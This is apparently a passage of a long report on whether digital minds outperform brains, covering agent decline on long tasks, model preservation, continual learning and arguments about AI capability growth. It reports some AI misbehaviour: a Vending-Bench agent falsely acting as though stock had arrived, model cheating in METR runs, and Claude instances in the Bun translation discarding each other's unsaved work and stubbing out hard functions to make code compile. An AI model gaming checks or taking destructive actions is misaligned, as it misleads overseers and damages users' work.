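Zhao therefore tested the same steps in tasks of different lengths. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. A small Qwen model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of this difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. In a second model, the longer lists accounted for about half of the difference.

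When Zhao gave the Qwen model the correct result of step 24 and asked it to do the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to what it was on short tasks. To do this in practice, someone would have to know that the intermediate result was right.

An agent's own mistakes can also make it less reliable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, then put errors into the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, perhaps because training teaches them to continue a text in the way it began. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering mostly didn't.

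### A year of running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can keep going for much longer by having them run a simulated vending machine business. All the leading models became much less active after about 120 simulated days. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as though its stock had arrived when it hadn't, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI because it was still paying a daily fee of $2. The failures were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up.

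In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), eight newer models ran an online shop for 365 simulated days. Each model worked with two agent programs, a minimal one and one that also offered tools for memory and planning. Three people without experience in online selling did the same job and ended with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best combination of model and program ended with 27 percent of that.

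The people stayed active all year, but many of the models did less and less. With the minimal program, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68 percent of its decision periods in the first quarter of the year and 23 percent in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods.

GPT-5.6 Sol barely slowed down with the minimal program. With the other program, it became less active towards the end of the year but made more money, so staying active isn't enough to do well.

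Standard tests provide little evidence of how well the newest models keep working over several days. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Reports from actual work suggest that long jobs still need supervision. The Rundown AI reports that, at OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

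### Does this count as fatigue?

An agent's decline looks like fatigue but has different causes. The weights do not change, so an instance starting a new session is as capable as it was in its first. In Zhao's experiment, accuracy was already lower in the first half of the longer task, before the model had done any extra steps. The contents of the prompt caused most of the drop, much as models become less accurate when working from very long texts.

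Restarting an agent is faster than sleep, but it erases everything the agent learned during the session, whereas a person who sleeps on a problem still remembers it the next day. An agent can save notes before it restarts, but these can preserve the mistakes that made the restart necessary. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. That conclusion stayed in its memory, and the shop shrank from 47 products to three.

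Agents can get most of the benefit of working 168 hours a week if someone can divide the job into short sessions and check the result of each. Long jobs that depend on remembering thousands of small details are harder to divide.

### What ageing means for software

People's average scores on tests of mental speed start to fall in early adulthood, though vocabulary keeps growing into their sixties. A model's weights don't change with age unless the storage fails. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study at the physics laboratory CERN that found 128 megabytes of permanent errors in about 97 petabytes of data. At that rate, a stored copy of Kimi K3 would have about 4,000 wrong bytes out of three trillion. An operator can prevent this by keeping several copies, checking them regularly and replacing any that have changed.

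Chips age as electric current gradually moves atoms in their wires and their transistors get slower. Large cloud companies assume in their accounts that servers will be useful for about five or six years, partly because newer ones eventually become cheaper to run. But unlike a brain, software can move to new hardware before the old hardware fails.

Companies usually retire models because they have better ones, not because the old ones have decayed. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, 15 months after its release, then brought it back for paying customers after many users complained. Later that year, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model can start again exactly where it left off, however long it has been out of use, if someone pays for the hardware.

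A preserved model also needs software that does the same calculations. Programs and chips change, and small differences in rounding can change a model's answers. Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off several optimizations to make repeated training runs give identical results. An old model can usually run on new machines, but engineers have to adapt it. Even a perfectly preserved model becomes less useful as its knowledge goes out of date, and further training may eventually make it worse at learning.

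An emulation could avoid the physical decay of the brain it copied if its builders knew which biological changes to leave out. Its mind might still age, however. Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible as they gain experience, even on perfect hardware.

### Starting every job fully rested

Shulman suggests a way for emulations to avoid fatigue without anyone having to understand it. An operator regularly saves an emulation's state and finds the moment when it worked best. For each short job, the operator starts a copy from that moment, then deletes the copy when the job is done. Shulman thinks this could make emulations several times more productive on tasks that take less than an hour.

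Longer jobs need another step. Suppose an emulated lawyer works well for three hours but needs two of them to read the files on a case. Each fresh copy would have only one good hour left to work on the case. If the operator lets one copy read the files and rest, then saves it again, every later copy can start with the case in mind and three good hours left. But none of those copies will remember what the others did, so the lawyer gains no experience unless the operator keeps one of them.

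The method also involves deleting many copies, 168 for a week of one-hour jobs. Whether each deletion is a death depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Shulman points out that deleting a copy is different, because its replacement never experienced the deleted copy's last hour. Some people might see this as no worse than forgetting an evening, but others would refuse to take part.

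Sotala mentions the alternative of editing an emulation's brain state to remove the effects of boredom and fatigue. This would be risky while scientists still disagree about what causes them. If people feel sleepy partly because their synapses need rebalancing, removing the feeling would leave the synapses unbalanced. Sotala adds that a general intelligence designed from scratch might not need boredom.

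Language models already work much as Shulman describes, since every new session starts from the same saved weights. They need no sleep, and checkpoints and spare machines can keep them running when chips fail. Their work can still get worse, depending on how long each session is and whether someone can check the results before a restart. They avoid ageing only if someone maintains the files, software and hardware. The idea that emulations could always work fully rested is speculative, and the claim that digital minds never tire is overstated for today's agents on long jobs.

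## Continual learning and whether brains still do it better

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from ongoing experience without losing earlier learning. People keep most of the lessons of a hard week at work without trying to, but an AI agent loses what it worked out when its session ends, unless something saves it. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, many researchers see AI's lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest.

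Engineers can train a finished network further whenever they like. But new training can damage what the network has already learned, and very long training can make the network worse at learning anything new.

### Why networks forget

Suppose a small network estimates how many minutes a cleaner needs for a room. It has one weight for bedrooms, one for offices and one for carpets, and it adds up the weights that apply. All three start at zero.

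The network first trains on carpeted bedrooms, which take 20 minutes. The bedroom and carpet weights have the same gradient, so both rise to 10. It then trains only on carpeted offices, which take 30 minutes. Its first estimate for an office is 10 minutes, from the carpet weight alone. The office and carpet weights share the missing 20 minutes equally, which raises the carpet weight to 20.

| | Bedroom weight | Carpet weight | Office weight | Estimate for a carpeted bedroom | Estimate for a carpeted office |
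|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on bedrooms | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| After training on offices | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| After training on both, mixed together | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20 | 30 |

The network now predicts that a carpeted bedroom will take 30 minutes, although bedrooms haven't changed. It could represent both facts, as the last row shows. But the gradient for offices contains no information about bedrooms, so training adjusted the shared weight to fit offices alone.

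In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to single digits. When they then taught it to add two, it soon lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, because the loss can be sudden and nearly complete.

One remedy is replay, mixing old examples with the new ones, as in the last row. Another is to protect weights that matter for earlier tasks. If the carpet weight has to stay at 10, the office weight rises to 20 and both estimates are right. But if the cleaner then buys a better machine that saves five minutes on every carpet, the network should lower its carpet weight, and the protection prevents that.

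This is the trade-off between stability and plasticity. A network that changes easily loses old knowledge, and one that resists change can't learn much or correct what has become false. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further remedies. Engineers can give each task its own part of the network, or allow only weight changes that interfere little with earlier tasks. Both leave less room for new learning as tasks accumulate, unless the network grows.

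### How brains handle the trade-off

*A complementary systems account of word learning* points out that a network trained by gradual weight changes can safely absorb new material only through many repetitions, mixed with the old material. People often remember an event after living through it once. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains manage this with two systems that learn at different rates, an idea now called complementary learning systems.

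According to the theory, the hippocampus learns fast. It stores each event in a small set of neurons that overlaps little with the sets for other events, so a new memory does little damage to earlier ones. The neocortex learns slowly and uses overlapping sets of neurons, which lets it pick up what many events have in common. After one day in a new office, the hippocampus would store the printer's location, while the neocortex would take years of work in different offices to learn where printers usually are.

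The hippocampus also loses memories quickly, as *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* explains, so the neocortex has to learn what is worth keeping before it fades. It probably does so through replay during rest and sleep. This replay runs at high speed, according to *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*, which would give the neocortex many more chances to learn from one event, mixed with others.

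Some of the evidence comes from people with damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories and recall recent ones but often keep much older ones. The theory also fits experiments in which Nicolas Dumay and Gareth Gaskell taught people invented words such as "cathedruke". People could recognize the new words straight away, but the words did not slow their recognition of similar real ones, such as "cathedral", until after a night's sleep. The new words seem to have needed time to join the rest of the vocabulary.

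The division of labour isn't as neat as the original theory suggests. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* notes that people can learn general patterns within minutes, and that the hippocampus seems to help. *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the neocortex takes in new information faster when it fits what the brain already knows.

Brains face this trade-off too. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adults who were adopted from Korea by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could no longer tell Korean from other foreign languages. Later studies found that such adoptees relearn Korean sounds faster than other people, so some trace of the language survives. Hou and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment on a language model, in which part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable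 because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task.

Some kinds of learning also get harder with age. In 2018 Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues analysed grammar tests taken by about 670,000 people and estimated that the ability to learn a language's grammar starts to fall at about 17. Adults can still learn languages, but few who start late ever sound like native speakers.

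### Networks that stop learning

A network could have trouble learning new tasks even if it never had to remember old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are about half a million possible pairs. Later pairs are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy on new pairs would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

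The network's accuracy reached 88 percent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it had fallen to about that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple rules. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89 to 77 percent.

A simulated four-legged robot did worse. Researchers trained it to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good results. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. The floor hadn't changed, so a network can lose its ability to learn even when its environment stays the same.

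Part of the cause seems to be units that come to output zero for every input. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted total is negative. If a unit's total is the brightness of a picture minus 3, and brightness never exceeds 2, the unit outputs zero for every picture. A small change to its weights doesn't alter that output, so its gradient is zero and ordinary training can't make it active again.

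Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, assigns new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. It kept the networks learning for as long as the experiments ran. A much simpler method, penalizing large weights, also helped in many cases.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, one of the researchers, now says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they measured how well networks learned new things, and in the one experiment where old categories still counted, the researchers kept training the networks on them. A rarely used unit may also hold something important that is rarely needed.

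Language models lose plasticity as well, though slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After every round of eight languages, they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how fast it learned, then discarded the copy.

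At first, practice with other languages made Vietnamese easier. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, and the larger ones held out longer:

number of tasks before decline ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × (number of weights)<sup>0.827</sup>

A model with a billion weights should start to decline after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling the number of weights lets a model train only about 1.8 times as long before it declines. The effect was fairly small in these experiments, and the formula may not hold for models thousands of times larger. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, which is closer to how companies train models.

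### Keeping knowledge up to date

A language model's knowledge stops at the date when its makers collected its training data. Retraining it from scratch is very expensive, so the obvious alternative is to continue training it on newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, then asked them questions about news from before and after their original cutoff dates.

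Five of the six models improved on recent news, and five improved on older news too. Average scores on 13 general tests barely changed. The likely reason is accidental replay, meaning the models saw a lot of old material again. Only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in each new collection had never appeared in an earlier one.

The averages hide a good deal of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about older news, OLMo2-7B corrected 26 percent of its answers but got 9 percent wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes may be luck, since a guess is right half the time, but the average doesn't help a user who relied on one of the lost facts.

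The models that gained least were mostly those with the most training for their size. OLMo2-7B, with about 600 training tokens per weight, gained the most. A Llama model with up to 9,000 tokens per weight got slightly worse. A loss of plasticity from long training would produce this pattern, though the models also differ in other ways.

Reinforcement learning can cause even less forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. The model's score on competition mathematics problems rose from 33 to 45 percent during the mathematics stage, then to 57 percent during the other three. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which tends to change its behaviour less than imitating someone else's text. But a reward carries very little information, so reinforcement learning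 is a poor way to teach a model thousands of new facts.

Deliberately replaying earlier material helps models retain facts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught models a series of tasks made up of new facts. After five later tasks, one model retained 19 percent of what it had learned from the first, compared with 85 percent when the researchers mixed in samples of the earlier material. In another six-task experiment, with a larger model, replay preserved nearly everything, but the share of each new task that the model learned fell from 76 to 38 percent.

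### Notes, searches and new weights

Most agents today don't change their weights at all. They get by with a combination of other methods:

| Route | What lasts after the session | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Nothing, unless someone saves it | The model can use every detail at once | Cost rises and accuracy often falls as the text grows |
| Written notes | Text files | People can read, correct and delete them | Many skills are hard to put into words |
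| Retrieval | A store that a program can search | It can hold far more than a context window | The search has to find the right passage |
| Weight updates | New weights or add-on weights | Skills take up no room in the context | Old abilities may suffer, and the model needs new tests |

Notes are easy to use at first but become harder to use as they pile up. Ten thousand lessons of 100 tokens each would fill a million-token context window. Retrieval can pick out a few of them, but only if the program identifies which lesson applies. A note about an angry customer may be what an agent needs when a polite customer asks an oddly precise question about refunds, even though the two situations share few words.

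*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared putting examples in a model's context with updating its weights. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing its tactics as the defender improved. The defender succeeded 27 percent of the time without any learning, and 24 percent with examples of earlier attacks in its context. With the best method of updating a small set of add-on weights during use, it succeeded 75 percent of the time and forgot about half as much. This is only one task, and a stronger model might have made better use of the examples, but it is the kind of task where a skill is hard to write down.

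*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, mostly with one Qwen model of 8 billion weights. Two methods rewrite the model's prompt or keep a "playbook" of advice, two fine-tune the model on examples, two use feedback on its own answers, and two compress information into small add-ons or temporary weight changes. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every stage to see what it had forgotten and whether it was better prepared for what came next.

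| Kind of change | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three | Prompt rewriting learned finance quickly, then lost nearly all the gain during biology |
| Changed facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | Prompt rewriting picked up the most new facts | Self-distillation halved the model's score on facts that hadn't changed |
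| Slow, noisy trends | Whether a share price rises after a company's annual report | Self-distillation reached about 62 percent on later years | Reinforcement learning reinforced lucky guesses and got worse |
| Effects of the agent's own actions | Linked steps in an email program | A playbook and fine-tuning both helped | Nearly every ten-step chain still failed |

Self-distillation trains each new version of the model to stay close to the previous one. This protects skills when the subject changes, but makes it harder to correct beliefs that have become false. Reinforcement learning picked up some changed facts without a comparable loss elsewhere, but it depends on reliable feedback, which share prices don't provide. The compression methods saved computing but added little new ability.

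No method did well on every task, and some of the best scores were poor, such as 0.24 out of 1 on changed facts. The 62 percent on share prices is also uncertain, because few later years remained to test by the end of the sequence. Harrington and colleagues caution that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might rank the methods differently. Their main conclusion still seems safe: keeping a skill, replacing a fact and following a trend require different kinds of update. A system that learns on the job would have to work out which kind it needs.

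Some researchers want to build the division between fast and slow learning into the network itself. Transformer describes Google's Nested Learning, in which some weights change immediately while others hold steady, much as the hippocampus and neocortex are thought to. The test model, HOPE, forgot less than standard models, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real work. Ali Behrouz, the project's lead researcher, doubts that the approach is enough.

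### Is on-the-job learning the bottleneck?

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that brains are still better at continual learning. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play this way, he argued, however good the instructions became.

In December 2025 Patel added an argument based on AI companies' spending. The companies pay for training exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. People don't need to practice every program in advance, and if models could soon learn on the job, most of this spending would be pointless. One reply is that teaching a skill once and copying it is cheaper. Patel accepted this for common tools but argued that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, and expected human-level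 learning to take perhaps another five to ten years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning would be less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others think the problem hardly needs solving. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from human learners. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the same article, thinks models could transform the economy without continual learning.

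The results from late 2026 support Lambert and Mowshowitz most strongly in software and AI research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Patel treats such findings as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Software and AI research suit agents that can't learn on the job, because much of what a newcomer needs is already written down in code, test results and records of past experiments.

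But in MerchantBench, the year-long simulation of an online shop, even agents with note-taking tools earned far less than people who had never sold anything online. The test doesn't separate poor learning from poor judgment or lack of persistence, but it is closer to the jobs Patel had in mind.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, after thinking earlier in the year that it was most of a decade away. Patel now argues that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers and then speed up everything else, presumably including research on learning. In December 2025, Patel had called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find the missing method. Despite the shorter forecast, Patel (2026) still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models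 lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive.

Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic, though Amodei's milder one may still prove right. Forgetting was manageable in several experiments, and companies can narrow the gap by updating models more often. Three researchers discussed how far this could go in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张雅琦's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the discussion, the researchers expect new versions every week, then every day and eventually every hour, at which point continual learning would be solved.

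Charlie O'Neill gave the example of Composer, Cursor's coding model. Every five hours, Cursor tests an updated version and releases it if it has improved. But O'Neill said that when a model gets hundreds of tiny updates for a single company or task, it starts to lose general abilities. Beren Millidge added that a model can't keep improving this way forever, which is why companies eventually train a new one from scratch.

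### What it would cost to teach every user's model separately

A shared model can't learn everything each user would like to teach it, because users want different things and have private information. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes personal models that keep updating to reflect one user's values and preferences. The difficulty is cost, since language models are cheap to serve mainly because many users share the same weights.

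A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory has room for only one 100-gigabyte set of weights. If the chip can fetch those weights 80 times a second, 100 users who share them can each get up to 80 tokens a second, as long as their texts are short. If each user has a separate set, 100 users need 100 chips.

Add-on weights mostly avoid this problem. If each user's add-on is 0.4 percent of the size of a 100-gigabyte model, add-ons for 100 users take up 40 gigabytes. The chip then moves 140 gigabytes for each round of tokens instead of 100, so each user's speed falls from 80 to about 57 tokens a second.

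It is less clear how much an add-on can learn. Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Öncel and colleagues found that large enough add-ons absorbed recent news as well as full training did. At 3.6 bits each, 400 million extra weights would hold about 1.4 billion bits, slightly more than Thomas Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers from a lifetime. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that storage capacity is probably not the main problem.

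Personal weights also have to be retrained for every user when a company replaces its base model, whereas notes carry over unchanged. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, describe businesses that already have to choose between keeping an old model they have adapted, despite its limits, and switching to a better one and paying for the adaptation again.

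The other obstacle is testing, because a released model's safety tests, benchmark results and any outside approval apply to one exact set of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in early 2026 that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Emergent misalignment showed that a small amount of narrow training can change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations.

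Jiang and colleagues recommend that companies test every update for lost abilities, record who approved it and stay ready to restore the old version. This is feasible for one shared model. But if a million users each had a model that changed every day, even a one-minute automatic test of each update would keep about 700 machines busy around the clock, and human experts could not thoroughly examine them all.

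Liu and colleagues offer a partial solution. Companies often store weights as rounded numbers, so many slightly different weights round to the same stored value. If the stored values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a weight of 0.3 can move anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 and still round to 0.3. Their method keeps each weight within its range during training, so rounding the weights always restores the exact model that passed the tests. But the updated model still behaves differently, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the old tests cover it.

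A bad instruction in an agent's notes can change its behaviour as much as a bad update to its weights can, but a person can read the instruction and delete it. People also change as they learn, yet employers don't retest them every morning, because they can rely on long experience of how people change. Nobody has comparable experience with networks that keep learning.

Brains are better than today's trained networks at turning years of ordinary experience into lasting skill. This advantage is established but limited, because people forget too and learn some things less easily as they get older. Networks can keep learning under certain conditions, chiefly replay of old material, reliable feedback and new tests after each update. The claims that language models can't do valuable work without continual learning, and that notes and long contexts can fully replace it, are both overstated. An emulation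 that learned as well as the person it copied, without that person's forgetting or decline, is speculative.

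## Whether the advantages add up to greater capability

Even if every advantage on the published lists is real, it doesn't follow that digital minds can become far more capable than people. A mind that is fast and easy to copy is of little use for a job it can't do. The argument from the lists to large headroom above human ability needs four premises:

1. The differences between digital minds and brains are real.
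2. A digital mind can match human competence.
3. It can have the advantages together.
4. The advantages turn into better results.

In an essay published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, Danaher asks how well Sotala's list supports a similar claim, the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". Two larger arguments rely on this thesis. One is that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The other is that very powerful machines will cause disaster if their goals conflict with ours. Danaher finds the case for the thesis reasonably powerful but says the advantages are "not quite enough in themselves", because they must also be the right kind. A better memory, for example, contributes to an intelligence explosion only if it helps a machine design other machines.

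### People can use computers too

The main objection to the first premise is that people own computers, so the fair comparison is with a person who has one. That person can also store a million books exactly, search them in seconds and leave a program running overnight. This narrows many of the listed differences but doesn't remove them, because the person still has to read whatever the computer finds and type every instruction, both of which are slow, as with the pocket calculator. Genewein and colleagues accept that faster computers help people but expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately.

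Danaher also questions two of the claimed advantages. Extra processors help only with thinking that can be divided into parts. Perfect cooperation depends on how the minds are built, and self-interest might be a "good trick" that any superintelligent machine would have. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments support the second doubt, since the language models cooperated mostly when they expected to gain by it.

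### Does thinking need a bottleneck?

Chalmers supports the second premise with an argument that doesn't depend on any existing AI system. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave much as the original did. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that brains use quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use those processes too. If Penrose is right, this reply shows that artificial intelligence is still possible, but it doesn't show the same for digital minds, which are software on digital computers. Few neuroscientists share Penrose's view, however.

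For trained networks, the premise isn't yet true in every area. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that pretraining and fine-tuning need additions, such as continual learning, before they can produce human-level general intelligence.

Neil Lawrence's argument about slow speech is more troubling, because it implies that fast communication, one of the claimed advantages, could prevent a digital mind from matching people. Lawrence divides a mind's internal processing capacity by the rate at which it exchanges information with the outside, and calls the result its embodiment factor. He argues that people are forced to form the compact models they plan with because their embodiment factor is very high. A machine's is low, so it may never learn to form such models.

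The researchers at Google DeepMind respond that training on human data seems to give models human abstractions ready-made, at least to some degree, though they consider it unclear whether this is enough. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, suspects an "abstraction barrier", meaning that models can recombine the concepts in their training data but can't discover new ones in raw observations. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. That seems right, but no person from that time could have done it either, since it took many generations of people with telescopes and laboratories.

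Lawrence's ratio also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is about 10<sup>14</sup> for each bit of behaviour if people act at 10 bits a second. A model with 100 billion active weights does only about 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per bit when it writes ordinary text. But if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it chooses one of four answers, it does 10<sup>15</sup> per bit, ten times as many as the brain.

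Models also face a storage bottleneck during training. A model that can store only one bit per 500 training tokens has to learn general patterns, however fast it processes text. Lawrence may be right that narrow channels help minds form abstractions, but limited storage can have a similar effect.

### Advantages that get in each other's way

The third premise runs into trouble because some advantages compete for the same hardware, and others need opposite things from the weights. The 128 chips that Davies and colleagues modelled can run one fast copy of the largest Llama 3 model or about 12,000 slow ones:

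| Use of the chips | Tokens per second for each copy | Time for one job of a million tokens | Jobs finished in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast copy | 776 | 21 minutes | About 28 |
| 12,000 slow copies | 28 | 10 hours | About 12,000 |

The same chips can run one fast copy, which is better for a single long argument, or many slow copies, which are better for a backlog of separate jobs. A forecast that multiplied the largest number of copies by the highest speed would count those chips twice.

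It is hard for copies of a digital mind to share what they learn and also stay varied enough to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an accounting model. If their weights stay identical, the company can easily pool what they learn, but when one copy misreads a tax rule, the others probably will too. If each copy instead trains on its own client's books for a year, the copies will make more varied mistakes and can check each other's work. But their weights will then differ too much to average safely, and running 100 different sets of weights will cost the company more.

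Most companies avoid this choice by keeping the weights the same and varying the prompts. Genewein and colleagues call the resulting specialization "often superficial" and think groups of AI agents currently benefit mostly from working in parallel.

These conflicts weaken the third premise without refuting it, because an operator can rearrange digital minds from one hour to the next. One fast instance could write a project's plan, thousands of slow ones could then carry it out, and models from several companies could review the result. By contrast, a firm cannot turn twenty accountants into one who works twenty times as fast. Operators can choose the advantages that each task requires, but the lead of digital minds over people is smaller than it would be if all the advantages multiplied together.

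### Why progress might slow down

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Chalmers defends this claim by arguing that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and he compares what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could design. Thorstad objects that the Turing comparison is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful.

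Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- A claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- By Amdahl's law, one step that can't be sped up is enough to hold back the whole process.
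- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit hardware.
- Ability grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains.

These are good reasons to doubt that growth will keep accelerating, but AI could still end up far above human ability after decades of slowing progress. Thorstad agrees that diminishing returns are compatible with AI having cognitive advantages such as better memory and faster learning.

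Genewein and colleagues reply to the point about ideas with the same evidence Thorstad uses. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual pace grew 18-fold, or about 7 percent a year. They estimate that the effective computing available for AI, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. But this helps only if the artificial researchers are as good as human ones, and it doesn't make experiments run faster. The growth in computing could also slow for the reasons Thorstad gives.

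Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the unit of measurement. Chess ratings use a scale on which

odds of winning = 10<sup>lead ÷ 400</sup>

if one ignores draws. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points to a program's rating. The rating then rises in a straight line, but the program's odds against an opponent who started level with it rise from 3 to 1, to 10 to 1, to 32 to 1, to 100 to 1.

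Thorstad invites defenders of explosive growth to propose a measure of ability that has consistently grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, since it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But METR measures it mainly on software tasks that a program can score, so it may not reflect progress in work that is harder to check.

### Translating a large program

Two projects from 2026 show how far the advantages already produce results. The first involved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

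The gain came mainly from running many copies around the clock. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once. If all 64 had run for the full 11 days, they would have worked 16,900 hours, compared with about 6,000 for three engineers in a year. By this rough count, a copy may have achieved less per hour than an engineer. Together the copies wrote about 730 tokens a second on average, which a single copy of GPT-5.6 Sol can match on the fastest hardware.

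Sumner supplied the strategy, which was to translate the old code closely instead of improving it, so that the team would still understand the result. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong.

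The instances also needed supervision. Two minutes into the first full run, they began disrupting each other's work by running commands that hid or discarded unsaved changes, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when their task was to make the code compile, some instances replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

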